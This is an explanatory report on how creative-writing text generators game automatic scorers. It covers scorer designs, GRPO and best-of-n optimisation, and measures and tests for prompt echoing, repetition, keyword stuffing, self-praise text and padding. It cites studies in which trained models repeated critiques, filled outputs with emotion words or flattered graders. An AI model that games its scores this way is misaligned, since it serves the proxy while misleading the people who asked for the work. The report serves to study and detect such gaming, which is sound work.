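# How text generators game automatic scores in creative writing: prompt echoing, repetition and keyword stuffing

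## How creative text is scored automatically and optimised against the score

Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising a score through some feature that does not serve the score's purpose. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a program makes attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. In creative writing, the program is a language model that produces poems, jokes or stories (the generator), and a second program (the scorer) assigns the scores. A generator can get a high score by writing well, but also by copying the request into the poem (prompt echoing), repeating words and phrases (repetition), or filling the text with words that people associate with the requested mood (keyword stuffing).

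Take a small request: a melancholic haiku about rain. In English a haiku usually has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose the generator produces these two:

> Rain on the tin roof. / Your coat still hangs by the door, / dry since last winter.

> Sad rain, lonely rain, / sorrow falls in the grey street, / melancholy rain.

Most readers would probably prefer the haiku about the coat. An automatic scorer has to turn that preference into a number, and it may well score the other poem higher.

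### Why a score stands in for a reader

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a spectrum of tasks. Mathematics and coding are at one end, where a rule can give 1 to an answer that matches the reference and −1 to any other. Creative writing is at the far end and has no reference answer. A thousand good haiku could meet the request about rain without sharing a line. This is also a problem for BLEU and ROUGE, older scores that count the words a text shares with a reference. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a dataset of paired stories, cites an earlier conclusion that such metrics are not useful for open-ended stories.

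People can read the poems, but they are slow. For *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a generator of long stories and hired two readers with experience in copyediting or freelance writing to grade 60 pieces. Each piece took them 8 to 15 minutes on average, and the whole exercise took about a week and cost $750, including screening. The training run needed scores for about 6,400 new stories (160 steps, eight prompts per step, five stories per prompt). At the same pace, one reader would need about 850 to 1,600 hours to grade them, and training would have to wait for grades at every step. Calls to the language model that did the grading cost about $60.

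The optimisation pushes up a *proxy score*, a number that stands in for the *intent*. The intent is what the person who set the task wants from the text, here perhaps a short poem with rain in it that leaves the reader with a sense of loss. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the intent, which nobody observes directly, as $r^*(x,y)$ for a request $x$ and a text $y$, and the proxy as $\tilde r(x,y)$. They call the proxy misspecified whenever it fails to put texts in the same order as $r^*$. A proxy that gave every haiku a third of its true worth would still pick the right one, because the order would not change.

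### Four kinds of scorer

The simplest scorers count words or syllables, or compare sounds. A keyword formula might count the words in a text that appear on a list (sad, lonely, sorrow, tears, melancholy) and divide by the total number of words. The second haiku has four listed words out of twelve, so it scores 0.33, while the haiku about the coat scores zero. A syllable formula looks up each word in a pronouncing dictionary and adds up the syllables in each line. The haiku task in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) works this way, with a rough estimate for words missing from the dictionary. Both poems would pass its syllable check. A rhyme formula compares the sounds at the ends of lines, and it counts a word as a perfect rhyme for itself unless its designer rules that out.

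Similarity to the prompt takes one more step. An embedding model turns the request and the poem into lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, such that texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists, and the formula computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

A word-for-word copy of the request scores 1, the highest possible value. The main advantage of formulas like these is that anyone can check them by hand, but none of them can connect a dry coat with a missing person.

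A *classifier* learns from labelled examples to sort texts into fixed classes. It gives each class a probability, and the proxy score is the probability of the class that the user requested, such as "sad". *Shaer* (2026), a system for Arabic poetry, uses verse metres as the classes and has two metre scores. One takes a majority vote over the verses and records whether the winning metre is the right one, while the other is softer and uses the classifier's confidence. Optimisation can't raise the vote score once the winning metre is right, but it can still push a probability from 0.90 to 0.99 without changing the poem in any way a reader would notice. A classifier can detect far more than a word list can, including phrasing and context, as long as those features helped to separate the labelled examples. However, it often receives the poem without the request, so if the user asked for a sad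 haiku about rain, a sad haiku about a dead dog scores just as well.

*Reward models* learn from comparisons. People choose between two texts for the same request, and a model learns to give the chosen one, $y^+$, a higher number than the rejected one, $y^-$. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

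If the reward model gives the coat haiku 1.5 and the other 0, the formula predicts that people will choose the coat haiku 82% of the time. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$, which is about 0.2 if people chose the coat haiku and 1.7 if they chose the other poem, so wrong predictions produce a much larger loss and change the model more. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself, and adding ten to every score would not change any prediction.

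Fein and colleagues built a reward model for stories from 43,827 pairs taken from a Reddit forum where users write stories to prompts and vote on them. They added a layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number, and treated the story with more upvotes in each pair as the preferred one. Because older posts have had longer to collect votes, they only used pairs in which the preferred story was posted later. The preferred story was also the longer one in 65.25% of the pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. Without these corrections, a reward model can learn to favour length as readily as wit, since both predict votes. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) objects that a single number comes without reasons. Generative reward models address this by writing out an assessment. Jia and colleagues trained one that receives two texts, writes principles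 for judging that particular pair, then writes a critique, and finally scores each text from 0 to 10.

An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade text, and it needs no preference data. The simplest prompt contains the request, two haiku and an instruction to name the better one. Fein and colleagues run each pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour a text for its position in the pair. Most designers add a rubric, a written list of criteria. The judge prompt in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) lists eight criteria, including originality, coherence and the avoidance of clichés. It also includes a warning that longer, over-complicated stories are not necessarily better.

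To turn a rubric into a number, *Grad2Reward* (2026) gives a judge the request, the text and one criterion, and the judge outputs True or False. If the answer is True, the text earns that criterion's weight. For the haiku, a designer might give 1 point for the syllable pattern, 1 for rain and 3 for melancholy. Rajendhran and colleagues use a more detailed rubric, with six qualities worth up to 100 points in total and ten kinds of fault that can deduct up to 151. The judge must quote the story as evidence. They also add penalties, calculated by counting, for repetition and for missing the requested length, so their proxy score combines two kinds of scorer.

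Of the four kinds, the LLM judge is the most likely to recognise what the dry coat contributes to the poem. But it also reads the rest of the output, including any sentence the generator adds after the haiku explaining how melancholic it is.

### Three ways to push the score up

The simplest method, *best-of-n* sampling, does not change the generator, so nothing carries over from one request to the next. The generator writes $n$ haiku, the scorer grades them all, and the user receives only the one with the highest proxy score. *StoryAlign* (2026) uses reward models to choose the best of 16 stories in this way.

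Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, which the literature then calls the *policy*. A common method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. For each request the generator samples a group of texts. The scorer grades them, and each text gets an *advantage*, which in the plain version that Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use is its score minus the group's average:

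$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}r_g$$

To illustrate with made-up scores, suppose the group has four haiku, and a scorer that rewards mood words gives 7 to the one full of sorrow, 5 to another, and 4 each to the coat haiku and a fourth. The average is 5, so the advantages are +2, 0, −1 and −1. The update adjusts the generator's weights to make the first haiku more probable and the last two less probable. The generator is now less likely to write poems like the coat haiku, even though the coat haiku was the better poem.

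GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text the same advantage, so "falls in the grey street" gets the same push as "melancholy", whichever of them raised the score. Over many groups, words that appear more often in high-scoring texts become more likely, while words that appear equally often in high- and low-scoring texts stay roughly as likely as before. A clipping rule limits how much any single update can improve the objective by changing a token's probability.

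*DeepSeekMath* also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example that is about 1.22, so the top haiku's advantage becomes 1.63. If four haiku instead score 5.1, 5.0, 5.0 and 4.9, the top one's advantage after division is 1.41, which is nearly as large even though it leads by only a tenth of a point. This is awkward for poems, where a small gap between two scores may be only noise in the scorer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes this bias towards groups with little variation, and Baldo and colleagues leave the division out. If all four scores tie, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group. Ties are likely when the scorer returns only 0 or 1, as the LLM judge in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) does.

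The remaining method is *repeated rewriting against a grader*. The generator drafts a haiku, for example, and the grader returns a score and perhaps a comment ("line two has eight syllables"). The generator then revises the haiku, and this repeats until the score is high enough or the budget runs out. The method doesn't require changing the generator's weights, but it can be combined with training. In *Generate and Revise* (2021), a reinforcement-learning agent revises a poem to fit a rhyme scheme without being given a definition of rhyme.

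In the haiku task from *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, a program optimises its text against a grader without ever receiving the request. It infers the 5-7-5 pattern from the grader's replies alone and fills each line with words from bins sorted by syllable count. Because the target is a syllable pattern, the lines can fully satisfy the grader and still make no sense.

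### The KL penalty and the held-out measure

Designers who train against a proxy often put the generator on a leash. The *KL penalty* is a cost that grows as the generator's output distribution moves away from that of the original model. Wang and colleagues give the standard objective, in which $\pi$ is the generator in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

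The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over texts that the new generator writes. If the new generator is ten times as likely as the old one to produce the sorrow haiku, that text contributes $\log 10$, or 2.3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the haiku must score 0.23 points higher to offset the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* adds the penalty directly to the training loss with a coefficient of 0.04, but the term is optional, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it.

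Best-of-n also has a KL distance, even though it changes no weights, because the texts that survive selection follow a different distribution from the texts that the generator writes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute it as $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 0.64 for the best of four and 1.84 for the best of sixteen. This lets researchers apply the same limit on divergence to either method, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does. However, the KL penalty doesn't measure quality, so it penalises a move towards better haiku as much as an equally large move towards worse ones.

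A rising proxy score doesn't show that the writing improved, because both good training and gaming can raise it. To tell them apart, researchers need a *held-out measure*, a second measure of quality that they did not use to train the generator. Baldo and colleagues train story generators on a reward model and grade them on an outside creative-writing benchmark. If the benchmark score falls while the reward model's score keeps rising, they count it as reward hacking. Human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and train smaller proxy models on its choices. They can then measure the true score without human labels, but only because they have defined it as the gold model's score.

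A held-out measure is also a proxy, and it is more useful the less it has in common with the scorer used in training. Rajendhran and colleagues train against one company's model and evaluate mainly with another's. They acknowledge that LLM judges may share biases, such as favouring a certain prose style, which is a good reason to have paid two people to read 60 pieces as well.

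## Prompt echoing, repetition and keyword stuffing defined

A held-out measure can show that a generator's writing got worse while its proxy score went up, but it doesn't show what the generator did to the text. To describe that, researchers need names for the tricks and a way to count them. Many of the names come from exams, because people taking language tests have tried similar tricks on essay-scoring software. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, list the common ones as duplicated text, gibberish and injected keywords on the topic. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) tests essay scorers on answers with repeated sentences or keywords, and on answers with sentences copied from the reading passage.

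Samant and colleagues adopt a definition in which gaming misrepresents the test taker's true ability. That definition suits a person with a motive to mislead, which a generator may not have. The definitions here therefore leave out motives and depend only on whether a feature raises the score and whether it serves the intent.

### The three patterns and how to count them

*Prompt echoing* is copying the request, its style label or the grading criteria into the text. The simplest measure is the share of the request's content words that turn up in the text:

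$$\text{echo}(x,y)=\frac{|C(x)\cap W(y)|}{|C(x)|}$$

Here $C(x)$ is the set of content words in the request and $W(y)$ is the set of words in the text. "A melancholic haiku about rain" has three content words: melancholic, haiku and rain. The coat haiku from the previous section uses one of them, "rain", so it scores a third. Nobody would call this an echo, because a poem about rain can be expected to mention rain.

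For longer texts, it also helps to measure how much of the text comes from the request. Samant and colleagues slide a window of several words over the essay and the exam question, match the two while allowing for small spelling differences, and compute the percentage of the essay's tokens that match no part of the question. The remainder is the copied share. A thousand-word story that recites its request once would have a copied share near zero, even though 100% of the request appears in the story. Both measures miss paraphrase, so they would not detect a poem that calls itself "a mournful verse on wet weather", though this does much the same thing as copying the request.

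*Repetition* is reusing the same token, phrase, rhyme word or plot event because the scorer rewards each use, or rewards the added length. The usual measure counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words:

$$\text{rep-}n=1-\frac{\text{number of distinct }n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of }n\text{-grams}}$$

"Tears, tears, tears, tears" contains three word pairs but only one distinct pair, so its rep-2 is two thirds. With $n=1$ the measure also penalises every repeat of "the", so people prefer longer runs. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, used a measure of this type and found 43% repeated n-grams in one language model's output, against 0.5% in human text. Rep-$n$ can't detect repeated plot events, so it stays low if the heroine loses her ring in each of five chapters but the wording is different every time.

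*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a clear case of rewarded repetition, though in critiques rather than stories. Its model earned reward for writing critiques similar to human-written ones. At first the reward was recall, the share of the human points that the model also made, and the model learned to write far too many critiques. The researchers then switched to a measure based on F1, which also penalizes surplus points. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques. The reward for its critiques rose, while the reward for its final verdicts fell.

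*Keyword stuffing* is inserting words associated with the requested tone, style or theme instead of achieving it. The term comes from web search. Google's spam policies define it as filling a page with keywords or numbers to try to manipulate rankings, often in lists or out of context. One of Google's examples is a paragraph that repeats a phrase about app store credit until it sounds unnatural, so its definition also covers repetition. This report treats the two separately because a fix that stops one can leave the other almost unchanged.

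A raw count of sad words won't do as a measure, since good sad poems contain some too. The count needs a baseline:

$$\text{lift}=\frac{\text{share of theme words in the text}}{\text{share of theme words in comparable human texts}}$$

The comparison texts should fit the same kind of request. Suppose 2% of the words in published melancholic haiku came from the theme list. A haiku with 20% would then have a lift of ten. Anyone who reports a lift should also publish the list, because a longer list gives different numbers.

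Keyword stuffing is especially easy when a metric doesn't penalise extra words. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), which trains a model to recognise emotions, used a metric that disregards synonyms. Redundant words therefore didn't lower the score, and each additional word might match the reference answer. The model began to produce long outputs full of emotional words. A word list used to score poems can be exploited in a similar way if the formula doesn't penalise words that don't belong.

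### Four haiku under one score

Suppose the request is again a melancholic haiku about rain, and the proxy score is

$$S=K+2\,O$$

$K$ counts the uses of five words: sorrow, grief, tears, lonely and grey. $O$ is the share of "melancholic", "haiku" and "rain" that appears in the poem, which is the echo measure from above used as a reward. A designer might choose this formula with good intentions, to get the mood from $K$ and keep the poem on topic with $O$. Here are three candidates:

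> Gutters full by dusk / your umbrella by the door / dry since last April

> A melancholic / haiku about the rain, a / melancholic rain

> Lonely grey sorrow / grief and tears and lonely tears / grey grief, grey sorrow

The fourth candidate is the word "tears" seventeen times. All four keep to 5-7-5, so a syllable check would make no difference.

| Haiku | Score | Request words reused | Repeated word pairs (rep-2) | Share of words on the theme list | Score if $K$ counts distinct words |
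|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0 | 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Melancholic rain | 2 | 3 of 3 | 13% | 0% | 2 |
| Grey grief | 11 | 0 of 3 | 8% | 85% | 5 |
| Tears | 17 | 0 of 3 | 94% | 100% | 1 |

The umbrella haiku is the only one that suggests someone's absence, yet it ranks last. It gets no credit for rain because it implies the rain through full gutters, and the formula matches only the word "rain".

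The measures mostly identify the right poem, with some overlap. The tears haiku scores highest for both theme words and repetition, which is fair because it has both. The choice of $n$ matters for the grey grief haiku. Only six of its thirteen words are distinct, so rep-1 is 54%, but their order varies enough that only one word pair recurs.

A 5-7-5 poem can score at most 17, because it has 17 syllables and no word earns more than one point per syllable. "Tears", "grief" and "grey" each earn that maximum, while "rain" earns two thirds of a point and "melancholic" earns two thirds in total for its four syllables. Any poem made only of "tears", "grief" and "grey" therefore scores 17, and there are $3^{17}$ such poems, or about 129 million. Echoing is the weakest of the three strategies only because the designer gave $O$ a small weight.

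The obvious repair is to count each theme word once. The tears haiku falls from 17 to 1, while the grey grief haiku falls from 11 to 5 and becomes the new leader, so the repair curbs repetition much more than stuffing. It does nothing about echoing. The highest possible score is now 7, and this poem gets it:

> Melancholic rain / haiku: sorrow, grief, grey tears, / lonely, so lonely

The umbrella haiku still scores 0.

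### Self-assessment text, padding and decoding loops

Other faults can look like these patterns but need different repairs. *Self-assessment text* is praise or explanation that the generator adds to its own output, such as a line after the haiku saying how movingly it captures absence. On an internal creative-writing test set, Jia and colleagues found that such explanations had a mean length of 417 for a generator trained on a reward model that returns a single number, and 58 for one trained with the written-critique reward model. The added text may well repeat words from the request ("this melancholic haiku..."), but it isn't part of the poem, so a researcher can remove it, score the poem alone and see how much the comment changed the score. This doesn't work for prompt echoing, because the copied words are in the poem itself.

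*Padding* is text that adds only length. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work in which trained models padded their answers with repeated statements, complex formatting and empty phrases. Padding can therefore consist of repetition, which makes the two hard to tell apart by reading. One way to separate them would be to replace the repeated sentences with new filler of the same length. If the score stays the same, the scorer was rewarding length, and if it drops, the scorer was rewarding the repeated words. Padding can't be the explanation in the tears haiku, because the form fixes its length at seventeen syllables.

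*Decoding loops* are the most important of these to rule out, because they can produce heavy repetition with no scorer involved. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate procedure, called decoding, chooses among them. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts and extends those. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, the continuation reached the name of a Mexican university and then repeated it again and again. They found that, for most phrases they tried, even randomly sampled ones, each repetition made the next more probable. Their remedy was to sample from the more probable tokens instead of searching for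 the most probable text.

Decoding may not be the whole explanation. Welleck and colleagues mostly blame the training objective. They found that 62% of their model's top next-token predictions had already appeared in the preceding 128 words, compared with 49% of the actual next tokens in human text. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) points to the training data, finding across five datasets that models repeated themselves more when their training texts were more repetitive. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which trains small language models to read text from documents, also concludes that repetition loops are not solely a failure of decoding.

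A high repetition rate is therefore weak evidence of gaming by itself. The useful comparison is between the same generator before and after training, with the decoding unchanged. *Rubric Curriculum RL* gives an n-gram repetition score of 11.51 for its untrained story model and 13.58 for the same model after ordinary training on a rubric. Most of the repetition was there before any rubric rewarded anything. The paper puts such increases down to judges that don't notice redundant wording, which is plausible for the extra two points, but the scores alone can't confirm it. (Its own training method brought the score down to 7.52.)

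### Three tests

The counts measure how much of a feature a text contains, but they aren't enough to show whether the feature is gaming. Three tests help determine that.

The *removal test* asks whether taking the feature out lowers the score without lowering a reader's opinion. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran a version of it on answers to general questions, such as what the health benefits of regular exercise are. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, for instance jargon, and then rewrote the result to take the feature out again, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both versions. For 100 pairs per feature, three people each said which version they preferred. The researchers then calculated two rates. The *skew* is how often the scorer prefers the version with the feature, and the *miscalibration*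 is how often the scorer disagrees with the human majority:

$$\text{Skew}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1[\Delta s_i>0],\qquad \text{Miscal}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\,\mathbb 1[\Delta s_i>0]-h_i\,\big|$$

$\Delta s_i$ is the score with the feature minus the score without it, and $h_i$ is 1 if most people preferred the version with the feature.

Both rates are necessary, as the results for lists show. The scorers preferred answers formatted as lists in 89.5% of pairs, but that figure alone overstates the bias, because people tended to like the lists too and the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. These percentages don't apply to poems, but the procedure does if the experimenter replaces words instead of deleting them, since deletion breaks the metre. If sixteen of the seventeen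 "tears" are replaced with other one-syllable words that aren't on the word list, the score drops from 17 to 1, and few readers would think the poem had got worse.

The removal test also guards against calling something gaming just because it looks like gaming. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) added text to 545 short answers from a test of skills such as teamwork. A system built on a recent language model then scored the answers from 1 to 5. Restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer but did not change the average score. Pasting in a second copy of the whole answer lowered the average from 3.11 to 2.82. An earlier study they cite found that the same duplication *raised* scores by 0.93 on a six-point scale with an older type of scorer. Duplicating an answer is therefore gaming with the older scorer but not with the newer one. The only addition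 that raised the average in Walsh and Ivan's experiment was a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental, which brought it to 3.28.

The *recurrence test* is whether the feature appears whatever the prompt. Baldo and colleagues say that starting a reply with "Okay" is harmless unless most replies do it. In their counselling task, the share of replies starting this way grew from almost none to about 60% when they trained on the reward model alone. In their creative-writing task, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic". To look for such patterns, they show a language model 32 texts, two for each of 16 prompts, and keep a suspected pattern only if they find evidence of it under at least two prompts.

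Recognising a template usually takes more than one text. Samant and colleagues describe how human raters respond to essays built on memorised templates. A rater who sees a template for the first time often gives the writer the benefit of the doubt, and recognises it only after seeing nearly identical language several more times, having already passed the earlier essays. Someone who judges a generator by a single haiku may likewise miss language that it reuses across poems.

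The recurrence test is harder to apply to echoing because the copied words change with every request. A generator that copies "a melancholic haiku" into one user's poem and "a joyful limerick" into the next user's is repeating one habit, although the two poems share almost no words. Recurrence alone doesn't prove gaming, since writers also repeat devices as a matter of style, as Emily Dickinson did with dashes. A generator's habit is a matter of style if it existed before training or doesn't change the score.

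The *endorsement test* is whether the person who made the request would approve of the feature if they saw what it was doing. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) use a similar test. They instruct an LLM judge to count an answer as a hack if it exploits the stated metric "in a way the requester would clearly not want", and give keyword stuffing, verbatim repetition and flattery of the grader as examples. Sensibly, they don't count an answer that really does the task as a hack even if it is mediocre, such as a dull haiku about rain, and they have the judge record repetition loops under a separate label.

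Researchers can use the removal test as evidence about both the score and the intent, the endorsement test to settle intent, and the recurrence test mainly to decide where to look. The tests can give different results. An essay on the wrong topic fails the endorsement test, but Samant and colleagues don't call it strictly gaming, since the writer may have misread the question or typed into the wrong box.

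### Hard cases from verse

Poets have long repeated themselves on purpose, so verse is a good test of whether the definitions are too broad.

A *villanelle* has nineteen lines, and its first and third lines each return three times, so six of the nineteen lines (32%) are repeats. A repetition penalty set for prose would severely lower the score of Dylan Thomas's "Do not go gentle into that good night", but the poem easily passes the removal test. If someone replaced the returning lines with six new ones, its repetition score would fall, but almost any reader would think less of the poem, because much of its force comes from hearing the same words first as a general statement and finally as a plea to the poet's father. A user who asked for a villanelle would also endorse the refrain, because it is part of the form they requested.

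But a habit across many poems can be gaming even when nothing is wrong with any single poem. Suppose a generator writes a villanelle for every request because its scorer rewards repeated lines. Each poem might be good on its own, but the recurrence test would still flag the generator, and users who wanted a limerick would have reason to complain.

The *ghazal* is harder for a formula to judge. It consists of couplets, and the second line of each ends with the same word or phrase, as does the first line of the opening couplet. In a ghazal of seven couplets, eight of the fourteen lines end identically. A rhyme formula that accepts a word as a rhyme for itself would treat these endings the same way as those of a generator that ends every line with "rain" to raise its score. But in a traditional ghazal, a rhyming word comes before the repeated phrase and changes from couplet to couplet, and part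 of the reader's pleasure is seeing how the poet will get back to the phrase. A formula could check for that rhyme, but it would have trouble checking whether the phrase means something new each time it returns.

*Anaphora*, the repetition of an opening across successive lines or clauses, is common in scripture and speeches. The third chapter of Ecclesiastes uses "a time to" more than two dozen times within a few verses, but each one introduces something new (to be born, to die, to plant). In the tears haiku, the repeated phrase only leads to more repetition. A rough way to measure this difference is to delete the repeated phrase. Ecclesiastes would still list things people do in their lives, but nothing would be left of the haiku.

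If a prompt asks for a sonnet, a poem titled "Sonnet" counts as a hit on the echo measure. So does Wordsworth's "Scorn not the Sonnet", which names the form in its first line and is about sonnets throughout. Neither is gaming if the poem would still be a sonnet without the word. The problem is a text of nine unrhymed lines that an LLM judge accepts as a sonnet because it is titled "Sonnet". The removal test is easy to run here, since it only requires deleting the title and scoring the text again. If the judge's verdict on the form changes, the first verdict depended on the title.

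*Parody* can require the faults that a designer is trying to prevent. Suppose a user asks for a parody of a gloomy teenager's haiku. "Lonely grey sorrow / grief and tears and lonely tears / grey grief, grey sorrow" is now a decent answer, because the excess of theme words is the joke. Replacing half of them with something tasteful would make the parody worse. As an answer to the original request, the same thirteen words are keyword stuffing. Judging whether a text is gaming therefore requires knowing the request and the scorer as well as the text, and a filter that checks only the poem will sometimes get parody wrong.

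### Two objections

The endorsement test invites an objection from people who take instructions seriously. Suppose the user writes: "Give me a melancholic haiku about rain. I'll grade it by the number of sorrow words." The argument then runs:

1. The user has stated how they will grade the poem.
2. People who state how they will grade something are telling you what they want.
3. A text that gives the user what they want is not gaming.
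4. So seventeen uses of "tears" is not gaming. It is the best possible answer.

The weak step in the argument is the assumption that users who state a grading method are saying what they want. Sometimes they are. If the user had asked for a haiku with as many uses of "tears" as will fit, seventeen would be the right answer. But a teacher who sets a minimum of 500 words doesn't want 500 uses of "very". People mention a metric for many reasons, often because it is the only thing they know how to measure, and they still want the rest of the request followed. In the example, the user would have had no reason to specify a "melancholic haiku about rain" if only the count mattered.

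Meek and colleagues agree with this reply. In the tasks where they use their judge, every prompt states an exploitable metric, but the judge must still decide what the requester would clearly not want. It also rates from 1 to 5 how well the answer serves the actual request, ignoring the metric. The researchers assume what these imaginary users want, and they guide the judge with one example of a hack and one of an honest answer for each task.

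The definition of gaming assigns no blame. It could be argued that the generator did nothing wrong because the user could have been clearer, and that may be right, but the definition would still apply. The argument doesn't fit most training runs anyway, because the users whose requests appear in the training data typically never mention a metric, and someone else chose the scorer.

The other, more basic objection is that there is no fact about how good a poem is apart from its score. Without such a fact, we can't say that a poem's score rose without the poem getting better. The grounds for the objection are that readers disagree about poems, critics reverse their verdicts within a generation, and no instrument measures literary quality. On this view, "gaming" just means that a generator satisfies a scorer whose standards we don't share.

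The definition refers only to the requester's intent, so it doesn't require a fact about quality. People can be wrong about whether a poem is great and still be right that it isn't what they asked for. They don't have to score the poem either. Only the order of the texts matters, as in Wang and colleagues' account of misspecified proxies, so it is enough that the requester would prefer the umbrella haiku to the tears haiku.

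Disagreement among readers also doesn't show that there is no fact of the matter. Readers who disagree about two prize-winning poems would mostly agree about a haiku that uses "tears" seventeen times, and the cruder forms of gaming produce work of similarly low quality. If some readers sincerely liked the haiku as an experiment, and one of them had requested it, then it served the intent of the request and wasn't gaming.

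The objection has force in the middle of the range. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people preferred the more sycophantic answer about half the time, while LLM judges preferred it in roughly 75% to 85% of cases. The judges valued sycophancy more than people did as a group, but this doesn't show that any particular sycophantic answer was worse, since about half of the human verdicts favored the sycophantic answer. The same is probably true of ornate prose. Some requesters also don't know what they want until they have read a few drafts, so at first there may be no intent for a text to miss.

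This problem also arises when the held-out measure is another program, as with the creative-writing benchmark that Baldo and colleagues use. If the benchmark score falls while the reward rises, that shows only that the two scores have diverged. Someone has to read the stories to determine which score is wrong.

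## Theory: why raising an imperfect score produces these patterns

Theorists can put the problem of who reads the stories aside by assuming that the requester's opinion of every text is a number, $r^*$. The proxy score is then that number plus an error:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+e(x,y)$$

The error $e$, or bias, is positive when a text's score is too high and negative when it is too low. Suppose the requester would give the umbrella haiku 10 and the tears haiku 1. The formula in the previous section gave them 0 and 17, so their biases are −10 and +16. Wang and colleagues use the same quantity with the opposite sign and call it the proxy gap.

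### When optimisation feeds the bias

Some biases in a score do no harm. Adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Dividing every score by three also preserves the ranking, even though the bias then differs from text to text.

What matters is how the bias lines up with quality among the texts that the generator currently writes. Suppose optimisation multiplies the probability of each text by $\exp(\lambda\tilde r)$ and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The number $\lambda$ measures how hard the optimisation pushes. Differentiating the averages with respect to $\lambda$ gives

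$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb E[r^*]=\operatorname{Var}(r^*)+\operatorname{Cov}(r^*,e),\qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb E[e]=\operatorname{Var}(e)+\operatorname{Cov}(r^*,e)$$

The variance measures how much a quantity differs between texts, and the covariance is positive if good texts also tend to be overrated. The two rates add up to the variance of the proxy score, which is never negative, so the score keeps rising even if the writing gets worse. Quality rises too, unless the overrated texts are so much worse than the others that the covariance is negative and larger in size than the variance of quality.

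If the bias is pure noise, unrelated to quality, the covariance is zero and quality can't fall. Gao and colleagues work out this case for normally distributed quality and noise. Of every point by which a selected text's score exceeds the average, the share that reflects real quality is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r^*)}{\operatorname{Var}(r^*)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

If quality and noise vary equally, half of the gain in score reflects better quality. Such noise explains why optimised texts are worse than their scores suggest, but not why they would be worse than the originals.

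For quality to fall as the score rises, the scorer must reward a feature whose relationship with quality changes as the generator uses more of it. Among ordinary haiku, a poem with one mood word may well be sadder than a poem with none, so counting mood words is a roughly accurate way to score them at first. By the time the generator uses seventeen, each additional mood word makes the poem worse but still earns a point. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length: if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model may learn to reward length without limit.

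This is a case of Goodhart's law, which comes from Charles Goodhart's 1975 writing on British monetary policy. Its modern wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divide such cases into four types, which Gao and colleagues apply to their results. The noise case is *regressional* and the mood-word case is *extremal*. In the *causal* type, a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Skilled poets might mention the moon more often than beginners do, but adding a moon to a beginner's haiku doesn't make it more skillful. In the *adversarial* type, the generator actively manipulates the proxy, which Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do.

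### A formal definition of hackability

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe to optimise at all. They compare policies instead of single texts. Let $J^*(\pi)$ be the average true value of what a policy $\pi$ writes, and $\tilde J(\pi)$ its average proxy score. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

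$$\tilde J(\pi)<\tilde J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi)>J^*(\pi')$$

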